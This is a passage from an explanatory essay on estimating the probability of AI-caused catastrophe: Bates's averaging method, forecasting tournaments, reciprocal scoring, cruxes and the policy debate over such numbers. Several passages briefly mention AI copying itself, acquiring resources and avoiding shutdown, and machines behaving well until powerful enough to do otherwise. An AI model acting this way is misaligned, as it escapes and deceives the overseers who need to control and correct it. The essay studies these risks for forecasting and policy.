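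Bates borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. For each of the six questions, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplied the six answers together, and repeated the whole process 5,000 times. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. Bates's headline figure, the geometric mean of all the products, was 1.6%.

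Many of the products are low because a single low answer is enough to make a product low. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and later answers can't raise that because no probability exceeds 100%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, with a small chance that we live in one where it is terrifying.

The pattern is real, but the 1.6% depends on the choice of average. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the risk being 1% and to its being 50%. The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, is 25.5%. The geometric mean, the square root of 0.01 × 0.5, is about 7%. (Bates converted the probabilities to odds first, which would give about 9%.)

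The arithmetic mean is the right average for decisions about expected loss. If fifty planets each have a 1% risk of destruction and fifty others each have a 50% risk, on average 25.5 of them will be destroyed. People who don't know which kind of planet they live on therefore face a 25.5% risk. If they used the geometric mean, about 7%, they would spend far too little on protection.

Readers of the essay used a bet to make the same objection. Suppose your chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, and you gain $80 if you win and lose $20 if you don't. The arithmetic mean is 25%, so the bet is worth $5 on average, but someone who relied on the geometric mean would turn it down. In Bates's own results, if one world in twenty has a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average, which is more than his headline figure of 1.6%. Bates put the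 ordinary average of his results at perhaps 15%, and one critic put it at 9.65%, both at least six times the headline figure.

Bates replied that his data were many people's opinions on one question, and that forecasters have decent reasons for combining opinions with a geometric mean. His critics largely accepted this for pooling different people's answers. But after pooling, whoever has to act is still unsure of the risk, and must average over that uncertainty with an arithmetic mean. Bates said that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that his main point was about the spread of possible risks.

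Bates illustrated this useful point with a homeowner who believes her house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder tells her that the chance is 50% for houses wired by a man called Smith and 1% for all others. She should find out who wired her house before she buys expensive insurance. Bates likewise wanted funders to spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. The comparison is imperfect because the house is already wired, whereas how hard it is to control AI may depend partly on what people do.

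Randomly mixing different people's answers causes another problem. Suppose that an optimist answers 3% to each of two questions and a pessimist answers 33%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.09% and 10.9%, which average 5.5%. If a computer also combines each person's first answer with the other's second, the average falls to 3.2%, and three of the four products are below 1%. Bates admitted that his method was "incredibly brittle" when answers to different questions are related. They probably are, because someone who thinks machines are easy to control is likely to think that people can also contain a failure.

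A world can count as low-risk in his analysis because a person, rather than a runaway machine, is likely to cause the disaster. One of the six questions excluded cases in which somebody deliberately orders the machine to do something catastrophic, and respondents on average gave these cases more than a third of the probability.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran a successor to the contest and gave Bates's essay a third prize of $25,000. When it announced the results, Open Philanthropy (2023) said that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. One of the organisers added, in a comment under the forum copy of the announcement, that the entries had not changed the judges' views much.

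### Choosing a method

In 2020 Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox evaluated ten methods for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe, from asking one person's opinion to adapting large scientific models. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, replied that the easiest methods to use generally give the worst results.

Carlsmith's 5% took more work than Ord's one in ten, and readers can learn more from it. But the extra work went into the structure of the argument. The numbers he put into it were still one person's opinions, the easiest kind to obtain, and a more elaborate calculation like Bates's cannot make up for relying on them.

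Baum also pointed out that people only sometimes need a probability to make a decision. For instance, if a laboratory can easily stop an AI system from copying itself onto outside computers, it has good reason to do so whether the risk of catastrophe is 1% or 30%.

### Were the funders badly wrong?

By late 2025, people were arguing about whether estimates like Carlsmith's had done harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy and its allies of holding two bad beliefs before ChatGPT's release in 2022. One was that AGI was probably about thirty years away, which he traced to a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra based on comparisons with the human brain. The other was that the chance of ruin was below 10%, for which he blamed Carlsmith's "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy". He claimed these beliefs had controlled funding and that the foundation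 had promoted them at the expense of saner ones.

Yudkowsky asked people to prove him wrong by showing that someone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of ruin had controlled a substantial amount of money. He would not accept evidence that staff had been free to disagree.

A researcher who had worked at an institute funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that thirty years and 10% were a fair summary of the foundation's views in about 2020, but denied that the foundation had set out to promote them. He had once asked a staff member there for an opinion, and the person refused to give one to avoid influencing the people the foundation funded. He also thought the figures had made little difference to grants for technical research, because people usually plan for the case where AI comes soon, which is easier to influence. Another commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which people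 close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but asked for secrecy.

When Carlsmith released his draft, he said it gave his personal views, not Open Philanthropy's. The judges of the 2023 contest disagreed with one another, with estimates of the chance of catastrophe, if AGI came by 2070, ranging from about 5% to about 50%. But they gave these estimates after ChatGPT's release, so the estimates do not rebut Yudkowsky's charge about the earlier years.

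His critic conceded that Cotra's timeline had been too long, mainly because it left out the help that AI would give to AI research, and said that Open Philanthropy had found this mistake itself. Tom Davidson's report correcting it came out two months after ChatGPT, but someone who worked on the report said that the basic model had existed since at least December 2021. The critic also credited the foundation with taking seriously the chance of AGI within two decades at a time when almost nobody else did.

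Correcting the date does not bring Carlsmith's estimate close to Yudkowsky's view. If Carlsmith had been certain of his first premise and changed nothing else, his total would have risen from 5.1% to 7.9%. The rest of the disagreement is about whether people can build machines that do not seek power, and whether they can stop the ones that do. Yudkowsky's critic still thought 10% looked fine, because there had been little evidence on the matter. Nobody had built a superintelligence by 2025, so human survival until then was not evidence for either side.

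## Forecasting tournaments on extinction risk, 2022 to 2026

Carlsmith published an estimate and then collected criticism of it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute took a more direct approach by putting people who disagreed about extinction risk on the same teams and paying them to persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October, and forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT was released.

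The Forecasting Research Institute recruited two kinds of people. The experts mostly worked on dangers to humanity at universities, laboratories and think tanks. The superforecasters had built their track records mainly on political and economic questions that were settled within about two years. There were 169 participants, but published counts of each group differ. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the same write-up shows 88 superforecasters answering a single question, so the two numbers must be swapped. A 2025 post by the institute gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

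Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate groups, and the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for another round of debate. In a fourth stage, participants had time to revise their forecasts further. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results, reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions.

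### Paying people to predict each other

The organisers offered prizes for good written arguments and also rewarded accuracy. For events up to 2030, they could compare the forecasts with what happened. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the winners, so for dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*. Each forecaster gave their own probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The closer these predictions were to the groups' actual answers, the higher the score.

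Suppose two people in separate rooms each guess the number of sweets in a jar and get paid if their guesses match. If each expects the other to estimate honestly, neither can do better than estimating honestly too, which is why reciprocal scoring might encourage accuracy. But they would earn the same money if they both wrote down 100 because it is a round number. A reciprocal score measures how well someone knows other people's opinions, so if everyone is wrong by a factor of ten, the person who best predicts that error gets the best score.

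The tournament scored forecasters only on how well they predicted others' forecasts, so they could enter any probability as their own view of 2100 without losing points. Hadshar cites some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also more accurate on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

### What the two groups forecast

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for events caused by AI.

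| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The superforecasters put the probability of catastrophe from all causes combined by 2100 at 9% and of extinction at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts put them at 20% and 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

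The superforecasters thought AI about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity (2.13% against 4%), but about five times as likely to kill nearly everyone (0.38% against 0.074%). Those who gave low figures for AI extinction often argued that it would be hard to carry out, since millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from hunting them down. Others replied that an AI might only need to succeed once.

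The argument about remote places matters only because the definition of extinction is so strict. If machines took control and left a few million survivors with no say in their future, Bostrom would count that as an existential disaster, but it would not be extinction under the tournament's definition. The 0.38% is therefore not directly comparable with Ord's one in ten.

The expert figures come from only 29 or 30 people, who were not typical of their profession. About 42% of all the experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Members of that movement took an early interest in AI risk. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Even so, the far larger AI Impacts survey produced a similar figure, 5% in 2023, though its question was broader.

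People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of the institute's employees thought this affected the experts and superforecasters less, because the experts already had views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even if the effect were a thousand times weaker for them, it would still change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

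A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the experts. For extinction by 2200, the superforecasters' median was 3% and the experts' was 7%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' on the original question, but little more than twice as high for 2200 with AGI assumed.

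### Four months of argument

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge. The groups did not converge, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

This is odd if people update as Bayes' rule requires. When someone as well informed as you estimates a risk to be eight times higher than you do, their estimate is evidence, unless you have a reason to discount it. If both sides had moved halfway toward each other in log odds, their estimates of 0.38% and 3% would have met at about 1%.

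Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everybody else was. The gap between their near-term and long-term forecasts is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who believes the danger begins with much more capable AI would forecast the same way, but their mistake about other people's views is harder to explain that way.

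Participants gave more ordinary reasons in comments on the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. This participant's teammates, mostly a dozen people with anonymous usernames, often took more than a week to reply, and by then the participant had forgotten the subject. Another wanted to set up calls because long comment threads seemed a poor way to settle such complicated questions.

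People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so some of the disagreement about AI probably reflects different general views of how fragile the world is.

Forecasters with high reciprocal scores, meaning they were good at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk, but this is a weak reason to prefer the low estimates. The five AI experts with the best scores put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. The best sixteen superforecasters put it at 0.088%. Superforecasters scored higher than the experts only because they were better at predicting one another, and they belong to a small community that often discusses forecasts. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Also, anyone who holds an unusual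 opinion and assumes that others partly share it will score poorly, even if the opinion is correct.

The two groups did agree that AI should get the largest share of an extra $10,000 divided among efforts to prevent existential risks. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons ahead of AI only when the survey after the tournament asked them to divide $50 billion from scratch.

### The first scores

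By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of 172 questions. (It seems to have reached 172 by counting each deadline separately.) Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts judged on their own subjects. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to distinguish from chance.

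Both groups badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The table shows the average probability each group gave to AI's actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
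| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying these likelihood ratios would give about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. They clearly aren't independent, because all four came from the same general improvement in language models. The evidence is therefore much weaker than that, and it concerns only how fast AI improves.

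The experts also expected rapid progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Someone who generally expects technology to move quickly would have done well on AI and badly on climate, which may partly explain why the overall scores were level.

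Neither group's typical member beat the simple rules of forecasting no change or continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants did far better than educated members of the public. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts also helped a good deal, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

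The institute had hoped to use these scores to decide whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and a person's estimate of any of the long-term risks. Epoch AI's scoring of forecasts for 2025 found much the same for predicted dates. A longer record might reveal a connection, but for now nobody can use past accuracy to choose between 0.38% and 3%.

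The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the AI experts gave it 9%. The likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 if he does not.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to test the possibility that the tournament had simply failed to make people engage with each other. They published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about it. The worried participants came through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the effective altruism movement.

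The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing in writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant put in 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the disagreement.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The sceptics had little to do with the drop of five percentage points. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

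The definition of catastrophe was again narrow. It covered extinction, or a collapse that for a million years kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A commenter on the summary broadly shared the worried group's estimates of very bad outcomes, but thought actual extinction was perhaps five times less likely than those outcomes.

The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, shorter-term questions whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. The best crux for narrowing the groups' disagreement was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by 2030 that an AI could, without human help, copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the sceptics gave this about a 1% chance.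 If it happened, their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

Otherwise the two sides mostly wanted to know different things. The most informative questions for the worried group were about whether researchers were learning to control AI and, in one case, whether great powers would fight a war lasting at least a year. For the sceptics, they were about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of machines seeking power. Progress on most AI abilities and AI's effect on the economy, which people often argue about, made poor cruxes. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their own colleagues had changed their minds by 2030, presumably because such a change would mean something important had happened.

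### How much a question is worth

To rank cruxes, the researchers needed to know how likely each participant thought an event was, and how likely they would think the catastrophe was if the event happened and if it didn't. In one of their illustrations, a worried participant gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and a crux a 20% chance. Her forecast of catastrophe would drop to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these figures average to her original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%), as they must if her beliefs are consistent.

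*Value of information* measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer, whichever way it comes out. The researchers compared it with the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. A standard way to make this comparison uses entropy, which measures how uncertain someone is. For a probability p, it is:

entropy = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero for someone who is certain and highest for someone at 50%. The worried participant's entropy starts at 0.562, using natural logarithms, and would average 0.533 after the crux is answered. An oracle would reduce it to zero, so the crux gives 0.029 ÷ 0.562, or about 5%, of the reduction an oracle would. The researchers' matching sceptic starts at a probability of 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%, depending on the answer. By the same formula, that gives about 9% of an oracle's reduction. For at least half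 the people in each group, the project found a question that gives at least 5–10%.

Both sides can learn from the answer to a question without moving closer together. If they give the crux the same probability, neither can expect the answer to move its forecast in a particular direction, so the average gap afterward will equal the gap today. The gap shrinks on average only when they disagree about how likely the crux is, so that the answer surprises one side more than the other.

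Suppose that the worried side starts at 20%, gives the METR crux an even chance, and would go to 25% or 15%. The sceptics give it a 1% chance and would go from 0.1% to 1% or stay close to 0.1%. The gap is now about 20 points, and it would become 24 if the event happened and 15 if it did not. An onlooker who gives the event a 25% chance expects a gap of about 17. (The worried side's numbers and the onlooker's are invented.)

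Rosenberg and colleagues expected the real crux to narrow the gap by less than this. For the median pair of participants, they expected it to fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The researchers had hoped for a larger reduction, but they noted that two people who know of a question that would settle most of their disagreement will probably disagree less in the first place.

*Conditional trees* extend the same idea to a sequence of questions. Experts start with the most informative crux they can find and split the future into two branches, one where the event happens and one where it does not. They then look for the most informative next question within each branch. Suppose the worried participant above is in the branch where her crux did not happen, and stands at 29.7%. A later event has a 30% chance in that branch, and would move her to 50% if it happened and 21% if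 it did not. The finished tree has three ends:

- a 20% chance of ending at 6.2%
- a 24% chance of ending at 50%
- a 56% chance of ending at 21%

These still average 25%, but the two questions together now have about 11% of an oracle's value instead of 5%. The second question is unnecessary if the first event happens.

A tree keeps more information than Carlsmith's list of premises, which follows only the path on which everything goes wrong. It can also show how people would react to several events happening together, which Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledged they did not know because they had asked about each of their cruxes separately. However, a tree requires many judgements. A full tree with five yes-or-no questions in a row has 32 ends, and somebody has to imagine a probability for each. A high value of information also shows only that a person *expects* to change their mind.

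### The same fear on different timescales

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically important fields. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause something terrible in the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a collapse in human well-being.

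The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. If the sceptics' 30% probability of terrible outcomes within a thousand years were spread evenly over that period, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. That is nearly twenty times the 0.12% they gave for an existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore have thought that most of the danger comes later, or that most of the terrible outcomes would fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

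Several sceptics objected to being thought of as unconcerned. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had much the same dispute about reference classes in 2008, and no forecasting question that resolved by 2030 was likely to end the disagreement.

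### The expert panel in 2026

In June 2025 the institute began surveying the same people repeatedly to see how their opinions changed. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Participants in the first three rounds spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

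In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This is a far harder test than matching a well-trained person at a range of tasks.

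The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional, the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by then (half of 80%), not 50%.

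The question is also about what other panellists will say, so it has the same weakness as reciprocal scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute has had trouble with this kind of wording before. *Introducing LEAP* presented some predictions of other people's answers as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected its report after readers pointed this out.

The panel's opinions have moved, mostly towards expecting a larger effect from AI. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, where 8 is the most important technology of a century, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between the groups. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. They forecast that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take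 people about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already reported an AI that could do this for tasks of three hours and six minutes.

In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, experts forecast the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, both from any cause and directly because of AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They gave an AI catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. They gave a catastrophe from any cause a 4.2% chance by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

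The 5% is less than half the AI experts' 2022 estimate and more than twice the superforecasters'. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, whom the tournament's AI group did not, and different people gave the two sets of answers, so the lower figure does not mean that experts have become less worried. Only later rounds with the same panel can show whether opinion is changing.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute added forecasts by AI models in a project called the Automated AI Risk Outlook. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median forecast of four leading models for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute trusts these forecasts partly because a model had matched superforecasters on its forecasting test in July. But that test again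 used questions that can be scored soon, and the models' agreement with people adds little evidence because the models have presumably learned from much of the writing that shaped the human forecasts.

The project also asks about much smaller disasters, such as AI incidents that together cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees this as one of its advantages, because people can observe losses of this size and may learn from them about larger ones. Several years without such losses should be reassuring if large disasters grow out of the same failures as small ones. But Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that the most dangerous machines would behave well until they were powerful enough to do otherwise, and in that case those years would look much the same whether or not a catastrophe was coming.

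## The dispute over using these probabilities in policy

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce future risks from advanced AI, and called for an approach grounded in "empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was little scientific evidence of such harm. Surveys and forecasting tournaments could not supply that evidence, because they measured what people believed about the danger.

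The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that governments should not act on such probabilities. They did not object to researchers forecasting extinction or companies using the forecasts. But they thought that a government has to explain why it restricts what people may do, and that nobody could explain how these numbers were justified.

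### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor thought a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, reasoning from a trusted model, or pointing to a record of good judgement.

Car insurers can estimate the chance of an accident by counting how often similar drivers have had one, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. To estimate the risk from AI, people have tried several reference classes, or sets of comparable past events, including extinctions of animal species, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligence or to lose control of it. They accepted that no event has a single correct reference class, so their objection is that the problem is more severe for AI than for car insurance.

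A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to estimate how often larger ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. The nearest equivalent models for AI assume that a machine needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people could control the machine.

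This leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants' written reasons were mostly speculation about what a superintelligence might do, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence in them that an expert's hunch was better than anyone else's.

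They also relied on the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit freedom "based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download would take something useful from many people and companies, who could fairly ask for a better reason than someone's guess.

The principle is attractive, but people who would die in a catastrophe could also reasonably reject the belief that the risk is negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restriction, which is a political view that evidence about AI could not prove or disprove.

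### How many forecasts would reveal an error

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust through past accuracy, but this is difficult with rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of n independent events, and none happens. If 1% was the correct probability for every event, the chance of this result is 0.99^n, which falls below 5%, a common threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, once n reaches 299.

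Rejecting a forecast of 1% takes about 300 questions without a single occurrence. Rejecting 3%, the AI experts' median for extinction, takes about 100, and rejecting 0.1% takes about 3,000. The tournament's first scores covered only 38 questions of all kinds. Even a test with 300 questions can miss a large error. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 26% chance that at least one event happens, and the test then fails to reject the forecast of 1%, which is ten times too high.

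In a more extreme example, two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1% and so exaggerates any risk smaller than that. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that, under the Brier score, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of outscoring the second. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely, each would have to make about a hundred million.

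They concluded that this sort of exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable", but their figure of a trillion questions depends on how they set up the contest. Their two forecasters answer different questions, so chance differences between the questions outweigh the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and roughly 80,000 questions are enough to detect the exaggeration with the Brier score. If every question is about an event that rare, about a thousand should be enough.

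A forecasting website could collect a thousand questions about rare events such as earthquakes, plane crashes and bank failures. It is harder to establish whether skill on those questions carries over to forecasts about superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record on elections would not make that forecast credible.

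Narayanan and Kapoor did see a use for forecasts of nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs, but even these can mislead because of how a question is worded. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They thought policymakers could learn very little from that measure.

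### Are the published figures too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that the published estimates exaggerate the risk. They argued that the selection bias that may distort surveys of AI researchers could also affect forecasters, because people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring may also push estimates up. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so guessing high is safer.

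The point about scoring is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. She can expect the best logarithmic score if she reports the mean, about 3.4%, although the middle value is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the middle value might be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But someone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the mean, for the same reason that Bates's critics preferred the mean to his 1.6%.

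Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that forecasters might also have reasons to guess too low. They found those reasons less persuasive and left them out, because people were using high estimates to justify restrictions. This may be fair in a debate about a proposed law, but it is a poor way to find out how large the risk is, since looking only for reasons that an estimate is too high will push any estimate down.

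### Why state a number at all?

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is already making a forecast, even if they express it with a word like "negligible". People understand such words very differently, whereas a number lets others check what someone believes. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at one in a million. She also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These beliefs are inconsistent, because the attack scenario alone contributes a risk of 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total estimate. Nobody could have noticed the inconsistency if she had said only that the risk was tiny and that an attack would worry her.

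Numbers also show when opinion is shifting. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still printing articles that ruled an invasion out. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast was useful even though the event was unique, but troops were visibly gathering at the border and the question was settled within weeks. Forecasters estimating the chance of extinction by 2100 have no comparably visible evidence and can't check their estimates so soon.

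Defenders add that people can be held accountable for their forecasts. If the pace of AI progress repeatedly surprises someone, it is reasonable to trust them less on that subject. But the tournament's first scores did not show whose extinction estimate a government should discard.

The best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that not knowing the risk also makes confident reassurance hard to justify. They wrote that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting under their essay asked how they could know this if nobody could estimate the risk. They could answer that comparing two policies does not require knowing the total risk, just as a person can know that a seat belt makes a journey safer without knowing the odds of a crash. But they would still need evidence about what restrictions do, and that evidence is hardly better than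 the evidence for the forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also needed a number of their own to argue that officials misread these probabilities. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. Khan's remark is good evidence for their argument.

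### Why sensible people differ by factors of a thousand

The blogger titotal agrees that the figures are more likely to confuse people than help them. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, where titotal makes this argument, explains in more detail where the errors come from.

Even plentiful data can be useless for estimating the chance of extreme events. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years, and the frequency of attacks falls along a neat curve as the number of deaths rises. When titotal extends that curve to the whole human population, the chance of terrorists causing extinction in the next fifty years comes out at 3 in a billion. But the data span about three powers of ten in deaths, and the extension covers another seven. If the slope were steeper by only 0.5, the estimate would be about 3,000 times lower (10^3.5).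 The measured slope changed by more than that during the fifty years.

Modesty can also produce large errors. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes guesses the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure there won't be one, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is roughly 700 times too high.

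Other mistakes make estimates too low. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5^6 is about 1.6%). titotal thinks the most likely flaw is that the stages were related, because a candidate strong enough to survive the early ones was more likely to survive the rest. An estimate based on Carlsmith's six premises could be too low for a similar reason.

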